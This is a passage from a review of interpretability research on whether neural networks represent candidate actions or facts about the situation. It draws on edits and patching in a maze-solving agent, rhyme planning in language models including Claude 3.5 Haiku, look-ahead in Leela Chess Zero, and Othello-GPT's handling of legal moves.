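The main reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021), came from researchers whose earlier findings were in question. They reanalysed recordings from 27 rats using the comparison between sessions and three other controls for drift. All four controls gave the expected rate of false positives on simulated neurons. In the real data, action-value signals remained above chance in several areas, including the striatum, under the comparison between sessions, and in nearly all the areas tested under the other controls. The researchers argue that comparing sessions may be too strict for their experiments, because every session had a similar pattern of blocks, so the values in different sessions resembled each other.

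This largely answers the objection about drift, at least for those recordings. The answer about preferences is less clear. Many neurons that followed an action value also followed the sum or the difference, and at most 22.7% in any area of the rat brain followed an action value alone. In several areas, the sum and difference signals together were stronger than those for individual actions. Shin and colleagues conclude that single neurons carry mixtures of these quantities. This seems plausible, but a mixture is weaker evidence that each action has a separate score.

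*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a more recent study in mice, reports recordings from 5,109 units in the striatum and finds that stimulating dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. This causal evidence makes it harder to dismiss all such signals as drift. To show that the signals determine which action the animal chooses, an experimenter would have to change them directly and see whether the choice changes.

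Both flaws can affect work on artificial networks. Successive steps in a Sokoban level resemble each other, so a probe for value can rely on slow changes over the level unless researchers check it against values from other levels. Researchers could also confuse preferences with values in the DRC, because its training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In the level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, the researchers changed one route's progress relative to the other's, which would affect both a preference and a pair of values. Improving both routes equally would help distinguish them, since a pure preference should stay the same. If the strengths turned out to be preferences, the losing route would still be a candidate, but its activation would indicate only how good it was relative to the other route.

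## Editing a fact and editing an option

Researchers edited routes in the Sokoban network and recorded what the agent did next. The agent's behavior alone can't show whether an edit changed an option or a fact, because changing either can change what the agent does. The test by separate edits therefore checks both the network's choice and its description of the situation after each edit.

The chess signal that is active when a knight on e5 would fork two pieces could represent the fork or the option of playing Ne5. If it represents the fork, strengthening it should change everything that depends on the fork. The network should predict that it will win a piece and that the opponent will reply differently, and it should play Ne5 more often as a result. If the signal represents the option, strengthening it should also make the network play Ne5 more often, but later layers should represent the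 same pieces, threats and legal moves as before.

| After the edit | State feature | Represented candidate action |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts of the situation | The edited fact changes, along with whatever follows from it | No change |
| The network's choice | Changes only where the fact matters to it | Shifts towards or away from one action |
| Other actions that depend on the same fact | Change too | Gain or lose only through the comparison |
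| The researcher resets the later description of the situation to its original values | The choice changes back | The choice stays changed |

The readouts have to come later in the calculation than the edit, since an edit can't affect anything before it. They should also cover consequences of the fact. If a probe reads the edited direction itself, its output will change regardless of what the feature represents, whereas the output of a probe for "White is about to win a piece" should change only if the network now treats the fork as real.

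Editing a settled plan would give the same results as editing a candidate, so the researcher still needs evidence of rival options. Adding to the logit of Ne5 in the last layer would also change the choice without changing the description, even though that edit involves no candidate.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited a network that steers an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, much like the imagined agent that might have learned to reach red things instead of doors.

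About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that tracked the location of the cheese. To test these, they replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

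They also tried setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, in some cases ignoring the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated a normalized probability for the shortest path to each target square:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the agent takes the i-th step of the path, so P is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. With P at 0.695, the agent has only about a 2.6% chance of following a ten-step path exactly, but it may still reach the end after deviating, so P does not measure how often the agent succeeds.

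For a third edit, Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference, which they call the cheese vector, made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese and often had the same effect as taking the cheese out of the maze. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

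This looks like editing a fact. The channels mark a location, and one edit changes the agent's moves at many squares, up at one and left at another, depending on which way leads to that location. Editing a feature for the option "step left" wouldn't do this. The agent also sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so the edit seems to have changed the information the agent used to decide without dictating the decision.

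The channels might instead represent a destination that the network weighs against the corner. Suppressing the option of going to the cheese would affect the agent's moves in much the same way as hiding the cheese, so the moves can't fully rule this out. Reading the cheese's location from later layers could, but the experiments measured only the moves. One control also gave a weaker result than expected. Replacing the 11 channels with activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed action probabilities by 0.88% on average, compared with 0.60% for 11 randomly chosen channels. The cheese channels may therefore carry other information too, though Mini and colleagues suggest that the channels they picked may just have a larger influence on the agent's moves.

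### Rhymes that are active before the line

The best-known edits to a possible option come from a 2025 study by a team at Anthropic of how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. As Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*, the team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

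A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It could choose "rabbit" when it reaches the end of the line, or represent the word in advance and write towards it. The team found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

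*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarizes the team's main results. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. When the team tried the edit at every token in one poem, it worked only at the line break. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined, either because its method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

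The design of these models guarantees part of the double check, because activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. An edit at the line break therefore can't change what the network computed at "carrot" or "grab it". The edit may still distort the information about the first line that reaches later tokens, because some of it can pass through the line break. A full check would test whether those tokens still represent the line as ending in "grab it".

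The carrot couplet is also good evidence of rival options. The model wrote only one of the two words, and suppressing that word led it to write the other. Both words were active on the same input, so the result isn't an effect of averaging across inputs, which was the problem with the early recordings from monkeys.

The evidence that the model scored the two words is much weaker. Suppressing "rabbit" is like deleting a slot in the miniature scoring network or a mark in the masking network, and either deletion favors the remaining options. To test for scoring, the team would have had to lower the value of "rabbit" while keeping it available, and find the point at which "habit" overtook it. Jacopin notes that the original account gives no numerical strengths for the edits.

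The team inserted a feature for "green" and could make the model end a line with that word even where it didn't rhyme. A process that checked candidates for rhyme should have rejected it, so it seems less likely that the model scores candidates, at least after the insertion. Perhaps the inserted feature was strong enough to override such a check, or perhaps the edit came after any comparison, and the model treated "green" as already chosen.

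### What later studies count as planning

Later studies define planning in ways that make this uncertainty hard to resolve. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. A model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later, and the same representation must cause it to write a context that suits that word. A model given "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but this fails the second condition if the model would have written "is" without that representation.

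In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) look for a feature that promotes a future word, then suppress that feature at an earlier token. They count the feature as planning if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between the next token and the future word, and removes the future word from the text.

Neither definition requires a second option or a value assigned to the first. A settled plan would satisfy both, and so might a fact. In Hanna and Ameisen's clearest case, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". They found "accountant" features in models from the Qwen3 family. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong.

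They also repeated the edits with the network's other features frozen at their original values, and the effects were much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through other features, such as ones for writing "a" or "an", rather than only by adding directly to the logit of "an". But "accountant" also answers an implied question about who handles financial records. A network that had worked out that answer would write "an" as a consequence, whether or not it had considered any other word. Hanna and Ameisen add that the features seem to represent the word in general, not just in planning contexts.

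Nainani and colleagues handle a related ambiguity with a category called "can't say". If the future word already appears in the prompt, they don't count the feature as planning, because the model may only be attending to a word it was given. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't exclude facts the model inferred from the prompt, like the accountant.

### Attempts to find the rhyme in other models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well, but no feature met their criteria for planning. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. On programming problems, features in the same model sometimes met the criteria. In one case, the model was about to write a comma, followed by an instruction to sort a list by its second element. Suppressing a feature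 for the "1" in that instruction made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, describing implicit planning as universal after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the scaled difference to a single token. When they did this at the last word of the first line, all the models could be steered to a new rhyme. For example, a line that would have ended in "where true joy will sing" ended in "bathed in a golden light" instead.

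Maar and colleagues tested whether steering had also changed the words before the rhyme to suit it. They deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the final word again. The steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own. Hanna and Ameisen found little such adjustment in couplets. Their edits produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the changed wording before the rhyme did not make it more likely. They left the steering on while measuring this, which may have hidden a small effect of the wording, so the test by Maar and colleagues seems better.

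That test still doesn't distinguish editing an option from editing a fact, because the last word of the first line determines what the second line should rhyme with. An edit at "wing" might change a fact, as moving the cheese does, by making the model treat the line as if it had ended in "night". The model should then write towards a different rhyme.

Edits at the line break are more informative, and they work in far fewer models. Maar and colleagues saw a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the question with activation patching. They took pairs of first lines such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", copied activations from one to the other, and counted how often the second line took on the new rhyme. Some of the results from patching every layer at once were:

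| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could also decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models still relied directly on the last word instead. In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time showed the influence moving from the last word to the line break around layer 30, with a peak success rate of 63% at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Patching only the route through those five heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. The test used only five pairs of lines, and success at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

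Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break may represent a requirement, such as "the next line must rhyme with fear", rather than an option that satisfies it, such as "appear". Three of the five heads attend almost exclusively to the last word, so they could be copying its sound. Swapping the whole line-break state would change the rhyme in either case. The original Claude experiment remains better evidence of a represented option because it edited features for particular words.

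Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting a word's feature at the line break strongly affected the start of the line but didn't redirect the rhyme at the end. In one set-up, 703 of 720 lines began with the inserted word, compared with none without the edit. Jacopin then used patching on pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. Replacing the whole line-break state at every layer gave the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch.

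The failure to find the mechanism in small models is convincing because the patch didn't depend on having identified the right features. However, only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for the patching test, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the finding applies, not as a refutation. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning increased with size within the Qwen family. But size alone isn't enough, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use the line break.

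### What an edit can get wrong

An edit can push activations well outside their normal range, where the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and the replacements by 7, and Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of their single-activation edit by hand on one maze. In Jacopin's experiments, the best strength varied from 1 to 25 between set-ups. In one set-up, inserting a different feature raised the word's probability to 33,860 times its starting value, up from 3.5 times with the first feature, but the resulting probability was still only 0.009.

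If an extreme edit damages the network generally, the double check can reveal it, because readouts of the situation should deteriorate along with the choice. Nainani and colleagues use a rougher version of this check by not classifying edits that produce nonsense. Patching also reduces the problem because it copies activations the network itself produced, though these may not fit the rest of the new input.

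Other parts of the network can also compensate for an edit. In the maze, moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing the 11 channels, so other components must also track the cheese. Maar and colleagues suspect that some rhyme information reaches later tokens directly from the last word, bypassing an edited line break. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unimportant.

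The double check can give the wrong answer when a network stores the same fact more than once. Suppose it has two records of where the cheese is, and the agent's movements depend mainly on the first. If a researcher edits the first record and a probe reads the second, the agent will head elsewhere while the cheese's location seems unchanged, so the edited fact will look like an edited option. To avoid this, the researcher has to find and read the record that the choice depends on, or edit all the records together.

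The hardest problem is that a direction can control the output even if the network doesn't normally use it. Jacopin found an extreme case with prompts that stopped just before the rhyming word. Editing the last token raised the probability of the inserted word from almost zero to 0.48 in one model and 0.85 in another, even though neither the suppressed features nor the inserted one had been active there. Setting an inactive feature to a negative value only adds a new direction to the activations, since there is nothing to suppress. Earlier software had reported rhyme features as active at this token because it read the activations from the wrong place in the network. At the correct place, the features' activations were exactly zero.

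Control edits with random features also had most of their effect at the last token, which suggests that the location reflects how close the edit is to the output. These edits were far weaker, and the random features' own words reached probabilities of at most 0.003. The rhyme features therefore had a specific effect, but this isn't evidence that the network had been representing their words as candidates.

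The double check can't detect this error, because pushing the output towards a word changes the choice and leaves the description of the poem intact. It also can't detect the problem that concerns Ma and Rui, which is that the line-break state in Gemma-3-27B might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it. A researcher can address both problems by starting with a feature that is active without any intervention and reducing it within its usual range. If the network was using the feature to represent an option, reducing it should make the option less likely, and returning it to its original level should reverse the change. The suppression of "rabbit" in Claude comes closer to this test than any of the insertions do, because the feature was already active.

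## Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

The Sokoban network compares routes internally, but it is much less clear whether Leela Chess Zero compares moves in this way. The dispute began when Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reported that one of Leela's networks represents moves it will make later and uses them to choose its current move. They studied an older and smaller relative of BT4, in a single run without a search program.

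In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black can only reply by taking the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move loses a piece for nothing unless the rook can reach h4, so a network that finds it must have some information about h4. Below, the landing square is where the current move puts a piece (g6), and the follow-up square is where the player's next move will put one (h4).

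### Evidence that the follow-up affects the present move

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules of thumb could not solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and discarded those in which a far smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept those in which Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and the opponent had one obvious reply, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

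For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that ruined the correct move according to Leela but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the follow-up square lowered the move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the landing square and the altered square, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the follow-up square became important in the middle layers, and the landing square had the most influence in the last layers, just before the network computes the move's logit.

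Attention head L12H12 seems to carry much of this information from the follow-up square to the landing square. A single number sets how much passes between them. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 such numbers together.

Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the follow-up move. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, the attention pattern resembles the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up square, except to the square the piece would come from. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

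Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up square. It gives each square y a score that depends on the activations there, h(y), and those on the landing square x:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(x))

U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns. The highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, since information about a later move affects the present one, but weak evidence that Leela represents candidate actions. White can't yet checkmate by playing the rook to h4, so representing that move isn't the same as representing an option for the present turn. The puzzles also have one correct solution, which Leela finds, so the experiments weren't designed to reveal an option that it rejects.

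A change to the network's description of the position explains the patching result at least as well as a change to a represented candidate move. If an extra black piece guards h4, copying the activations for h4 makes later layers treat that square as guarded, so the knight sacrifice no longer works. This explanation does not require the network to represent Ng6 as a candidate move and then reject it.

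Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. In a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper, Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes does, based on anecdotal evidence. Jenner also describes an alternative in which Leela examines one promising line and falls back on a safe move if that line looks bad.

### Look-ahead or a pattern that spans several moves

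A commenter on Jenner's post proposed that Leela recognizes patterns that span several moves. It might learn that Ng6 often works when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can move back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4.

A multi-move pattern of this kind is a complicated state feature, which the network could use to raise the logit of Ng6 without trying out any moves. This explanation also predicts the patching results, because the network can't check for the pattern without information about h4.

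Studies of Leela's features make the explanation more plausible. In the networks trained by Monroe and colleagues, many features correspond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. Lin and colleagues found a feature in BT4 that marks squares where the enemy queen threatens checkmate. It was right 67% of the time when active but detected only 10% of such threats. If it is part of a pattern, that pattern is therefore probably narrower than the label suggests.

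Lin and colleagues also examined a position with the same combination, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and an attention feature carried this information to g6. This finding describes the look-ahead in more detail, but "a rook can attack from h4" is still a fact about the position.

One of their edits can be compared directly with the test by separate edits. When they made the network treat the h7 pawn as defended by a rook, four later features related to the attack on h7 fell to zero. Another, which marks squares where White's queen could give checkmate, fell by 31.5%. The network's description of the position changed along with its choice, as expected when an edit changes a fact.

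Jenner replied to the commenter that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a spectrum. At one end, a network memorizes the exact squares in the Ng6 example. A slightly more general network also recognizes the mirror image, and an even more general one represents that the h7 pawn can't really protect g6. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads work across a wide range of positions.

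*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some support for this view. L12H12 tends to respond to sacrifices in which the opponent captures the piece on its landing square and the player then moves to a different square. It does so whether the sequence starts on the present turn or a later one, although there are exceptions. The study also found signs that heads specialize, with L12H12 mattering more when the line ends in checkmate and another head, L12H17, mattering more when it doesn't.

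How general the mechanism is doesn't determine whether it represents candidate actions. A program that lists the legal moves uses a general procedure, but its output is a fact about the position. A narrow, memorized pattern could also produce Ng6 as a candidate for later layers to examine. Showing that Leela's look-ahead is general would weaken the memorization explanation, but we would still need evidence that the network can reject the moves it represents.

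### Does Leela predict a win when it finds the winning move?

The commenter later tested the pattern explanation using Leela's other main output, which predicts whether the player will win, draw or lose. If the network finds the first move of a checkmate by following the line to its end, it should also predict a win. If it recognizes only that the move is often good in similar positions, its prediction might be much less confident.

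The test used chess compositions, which are invented puzzles that often look unlike positions from ordinary games. After removing problems with unusual rules or several winning moves, the critic had 1,895 positions in which White had exactly one winning move. Leela chose that move in slightly more than half of them. Among the positions with a forced checkmate, its average predicted chance of winning was about 40% when it chose correctly and about 30% when it didn't. The prediction for solved positions hardly changed with how many moves the checkmate took.

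The predictions also depended heavily on material. Even when Leela chose the winning move, its predicted chance of winning fell to almost zero if White was far enough behind in pieces. A player who had calculated the checkmate would ignore the missing pieces, so in these positions the network apparently often chose the right move without establishing that the move won.

Jenner replied that the compositions were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural. The original study had tried to avoid such cases by removing puzzles that the smaller network could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter but worried that it would select puzzles that transformers do badly on.

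The reply is reasonable, and it limits what the compositions can show about the 22,500 Lichess puzzles. But the filter doesn't rule out that Leela solves these puzzles using learned patterns either. Leela has 109 million parameters and the smaller network has 390,000, so Leela could have learned many more patterns.

Jenner and colleagues also found that their interventions affected the predicted result. Patching the follow-up square lowered the log odds of a win, and ablating all of L12H12 lowered them by 0.49. Information about the follow-up therefore reaches both outputs, at least in their puzzles. A multi-move pattern could have the same effect, since recognizing a winning combination should also improve the prediction.

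The critic also argued that if Leela calculates, longer checkmates should be harder for it, but it solved the longer compositions more often. Lin and colleagues report the opposite pattern for BT4 on ordinary Lichess puzzles, where its accuracy falls from 99.6% for checkmate in one move to 70.7% for checkmate in five. Neither result is strong evidence about how the networks work, because composers may give short problems especially surprising first moves, and long puzzles offer more chances for a mistake.

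In the comments on Jenner's post, the critic proposed a more direct experiment, which would train a new network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate. The training data for checkmates would leave out one tactic, but the data for moves would include it. A network that follows its predicted moves to the final position should still recognize the checkmate. Jenner expected a narrow tactic to transfer from one output to the other anyway if they shared most of the network, so even success might not show that the network follows its moves this way. Neither result would show whether the network compares that line of moves with another.

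### Two lines of play in the same position

Cruz tested for several lines of play by looking for positions in which Leela was undecided. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and after either one, give at least 70% to the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. The two first moves and two follow-ups had to land on four different squares, and neither the correct line nor the reply to it could create certain known complications, such as a checkmate. Only 609 of about four million positions met these criteria.

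Cruz altered each board so that the first moves of both lines became less attractive, then patched one square at a time. Patching either line's follow-up square often raised the log odds of the other line's first move. L12H12 seemed to carry information from each follow-up square to the landing square of the same line, without mixing the two lines.

This adds to the earlier results because information about two incompatible lines seems to affect the output in a single position. Leela can choose at most one of the two first moves, so the other could be the kind of rejected option that the test for rival options is meant to find.

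The increase in A's log odds isn't evidence of a comparison inside the network, though, since the formula that turns logits into probabilities would produce it anyway. Suppose each first move has a probability of 45%, and patching lowers B's logit by 1 but changes no other logit:

| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| A's first move | 45.0% | 62.9% |
| B's first move | 45.0% | 23.1% |
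| All other moves | 10.0% | 14.0% |

A's log odds rise by 0.73 although nothing about A has changed. The same thing can happen in the masking network described earlier. A researcher could look for competition before the output by measuring A's raw logit instead. If damaging B's follow-up raised that logit, some earlier step would have to connect the two lines.

The network's representations of the two lines might also encode two facts about the position. One feature could represent that a knight sacrifice works on one side of the board, and another that a pin works on the other side. Each would raise the logit of its own move, without any step that represents both moves and chooses between them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

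Cruz grouped the positions by the arrangement of their squares, and the groups in the main patching results contained only 36 to 111 positions each. Within a group, A's follow-up might matter in some positions and B's in others, and both lines would still seem important in the averages. Reporting how often both effects occur in the same position would solve this problem.

Lin and colleagues compared BT4's top two moves in individual positions and averaged the results. For each move, they found the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The shared features made up 7.05% of the distinct features in the two sets, which corresponds to about 13 of each set's 100. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was only 1.63%.

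They call this parallel reasoning. It is good evidence that different information supports the two moves, and pooling positions can't explain the result. But we would also expect separate sets of features from an output that computes each logit from a move's starting and landing squares, so two unrelated facts would produce them just as well as two options under consideration.

The influence between the two sets is more relevant to whether the moves compete. In positions where BT4 was confident, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8%. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, directions for the same box strongly inhibit one another. The 1.8% average suggests that BT4 mostly compares the moves at its output, although the average could hide a few strong connections.

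An unpublished experiment comes closer to testing whether Leela compares candidate moves. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner describes positions in which either of two first moves leads to checkmate. Leela still predicted a win when the researchers intervened on one of the moves, but intervening on both lowered that prediction by more than the separate effects combined.

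This is how a search should behave, because the value of a position depends on the best available move:

V(position) = max(V(A), V(B))

If A stops working, B still wins. But the fact "White has a forced checkmate" has the same structure, since it is true if either line works. The researchers tried this on only a few positions, not in a systematic experiment. Jenner also told Filan that they had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a particular different move. If adding the direction did that without changing the network's description of the board, it would be much better evidence of an option.

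### Moves that lead in one layer and lose in the next

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to track Leela's move preferences through its layers. This method removes the contributions of all layers after a given one and feeds what remains into the final step that ranks moves. The result is the ranking the network would produce if it stopped at that layer.

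The rankings of moves change a great deal between layers. In one puzzle, Black can sacrifice a knight on g3 and then give checkmate by moving a rook to h6. Early layers favour captures. After layer 6 the knight sacrifice leads with 26.7%, but after layers 9 and 10 a queen check that loses the queen leads. The rook move to h6 leads with 51.7% after layer 12. The sacrifice then returns to the top and finishes with 87.5%.

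The network never uses these intermediate rankings, which show what its output would be without the remaining layers. A change in the top-ranked move could therefore mean only that the network has improved its estimate of the best move, although it looks like several candidates competing and most eventually being rejected. The rook's temporary lead is especially hard to interpret because moving the rook to h6 is a mistake now but gives checkmate as a follow-up. The move's high score might come from information about that later move rather than from considering it for the present turn.

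Sandmann and colleagues then studied "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranks first after some layer but isn't the network's final choice. They found 8,648 of them using filters similar to Jenner's. In 87.3% the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check.

They repeated Jenner's experiments on these puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker effects. A probe could identify the follow-up in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 29.9% of the puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the link from the follow-up square to the landing square in L12H12 removed the move from first place.

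Forgotten puzzles are the best examples of a possible rejected candidate in Leela. The network has information that supports a specific move, and that move leads for a while before later computation ranks another higher. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still led after the last attention step, so the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must have put another move ahead.

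It is unclear whether that step rejects an option or only adds information. It might act on a state that represents the sacrifice and lower the sacrifice's score. Or it might lower the logits of moves to dangerous squares and raise those of moves to safe ones, without any representation of the sacrifice as an option. Because the step handles one square at a time, it can't directly compare information on two landing squares. Any comparison between moves to different squares would have to come from earlier attention steps or the final output.

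To investigate the role of safety, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer's preferred moves would change properties such as the safety of the player's king:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m after that layer, s is the present position, sₘ is the position after m, and c measures the chosen property. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured safe ones.

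They then edited the activations after the second-to-last layer so that reducing the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move. With this edit, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its accuracy on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

The edit shows that a preference for safety helps determine the choice. It doesn't show that the network restored a rejected candidate, because the edited network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the improvement must come from making Leela play more aggressively, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices. The edit also changes preferences across many moves at once. A better test of scoring would lower the score of one move while keeping its consequences and all the other moves unchanged.

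Another result counts against a full generate-and-evaluate search in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues played the correct move and Leela's chosen move on separate boards, then ran the network on both resulting positions. The network gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. If a single run had generated both moves and compared them using equally good predictions of the result, it would usually have played the correct one. Leela could still make a cruder comparison internally, or give too much weight to safety when comparing moves.

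## How Othello-GPT works out which moves are legal

A feature that favours a move in Leela may be active because the move is strong, because it is legal, or both. These reasons are easier to separate in Othello-GPT because it learned mainly from games in which the players picked legal moves at random. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer to predict the next move in records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

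In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must be on an empty square and flank at least one of the opponent's discs. Discs are flanked when they form an unbroken line, in any direction including diagonally, between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The flanked discs then turn over and become the player's. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

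Suppose it is Black's turn and one row of the board looks like this:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | – | White | Black | Black | – | – | – | – |

Black can play on square 1, because the white disc on square 2 would lie between two black ones. That disc would turn over, leaving black discs on squares 1 to 4. Black can't use this row to play on square 5, because the disc next to it is black. White could play there on White's turn, flanking the black discs on squares 3 and 4. Neither player can use the row to play on square 6. Any of these squares might still be legal through a column or diagonal, because one flanking line is enough.

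### What the network learns to predict

Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It processes the list of squares played so far as a language model processes words. After each move, it assigns each of 60 squares a probability of being played next (the four central squares are full from the start). The version that most researchers study learned from 20 million computer-generated games.

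The players in those games have no strategy, so if K moves are legal, the ideal prediction is 1/K for each of them and zero for every other square. This follows from the quantity that training minimizes, called cross-entropy. When K legal moves are equally likely and the network gives move a the probability q(a), the expected loss is

L = −(1/K) Σ log q(a), summed over the legal moves

With ten legal moves and a probability of 10% for each, the loss is log 10, or about 2.303. Giving one move 19% and the other nine 9% each raises the loss to about 2.333. Training therefore penalizes the network for preferring one legal move to another, even if that move is much better for winning.

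The target can safely be described as 1/K for each of the K legal moves, although Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the ends of the game tree. Taken literally, that would favour moves that lead to more possible games, but Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, describe the same generator as drawing each move uniformly from the legal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, checked a similar collection of about 990,000 games and found no clear departure from uniform choice after any common five-move opening.

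Othello-GPT's top-ranked move is almost always legal. It is illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Errors are more frequent when moves are sampled at random according to the network's probabilities, because this sometimes selects a move with a low probability. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games this way, and 885 were legal throughout.

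### How the network represents the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at Othello-GPT's best layer. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

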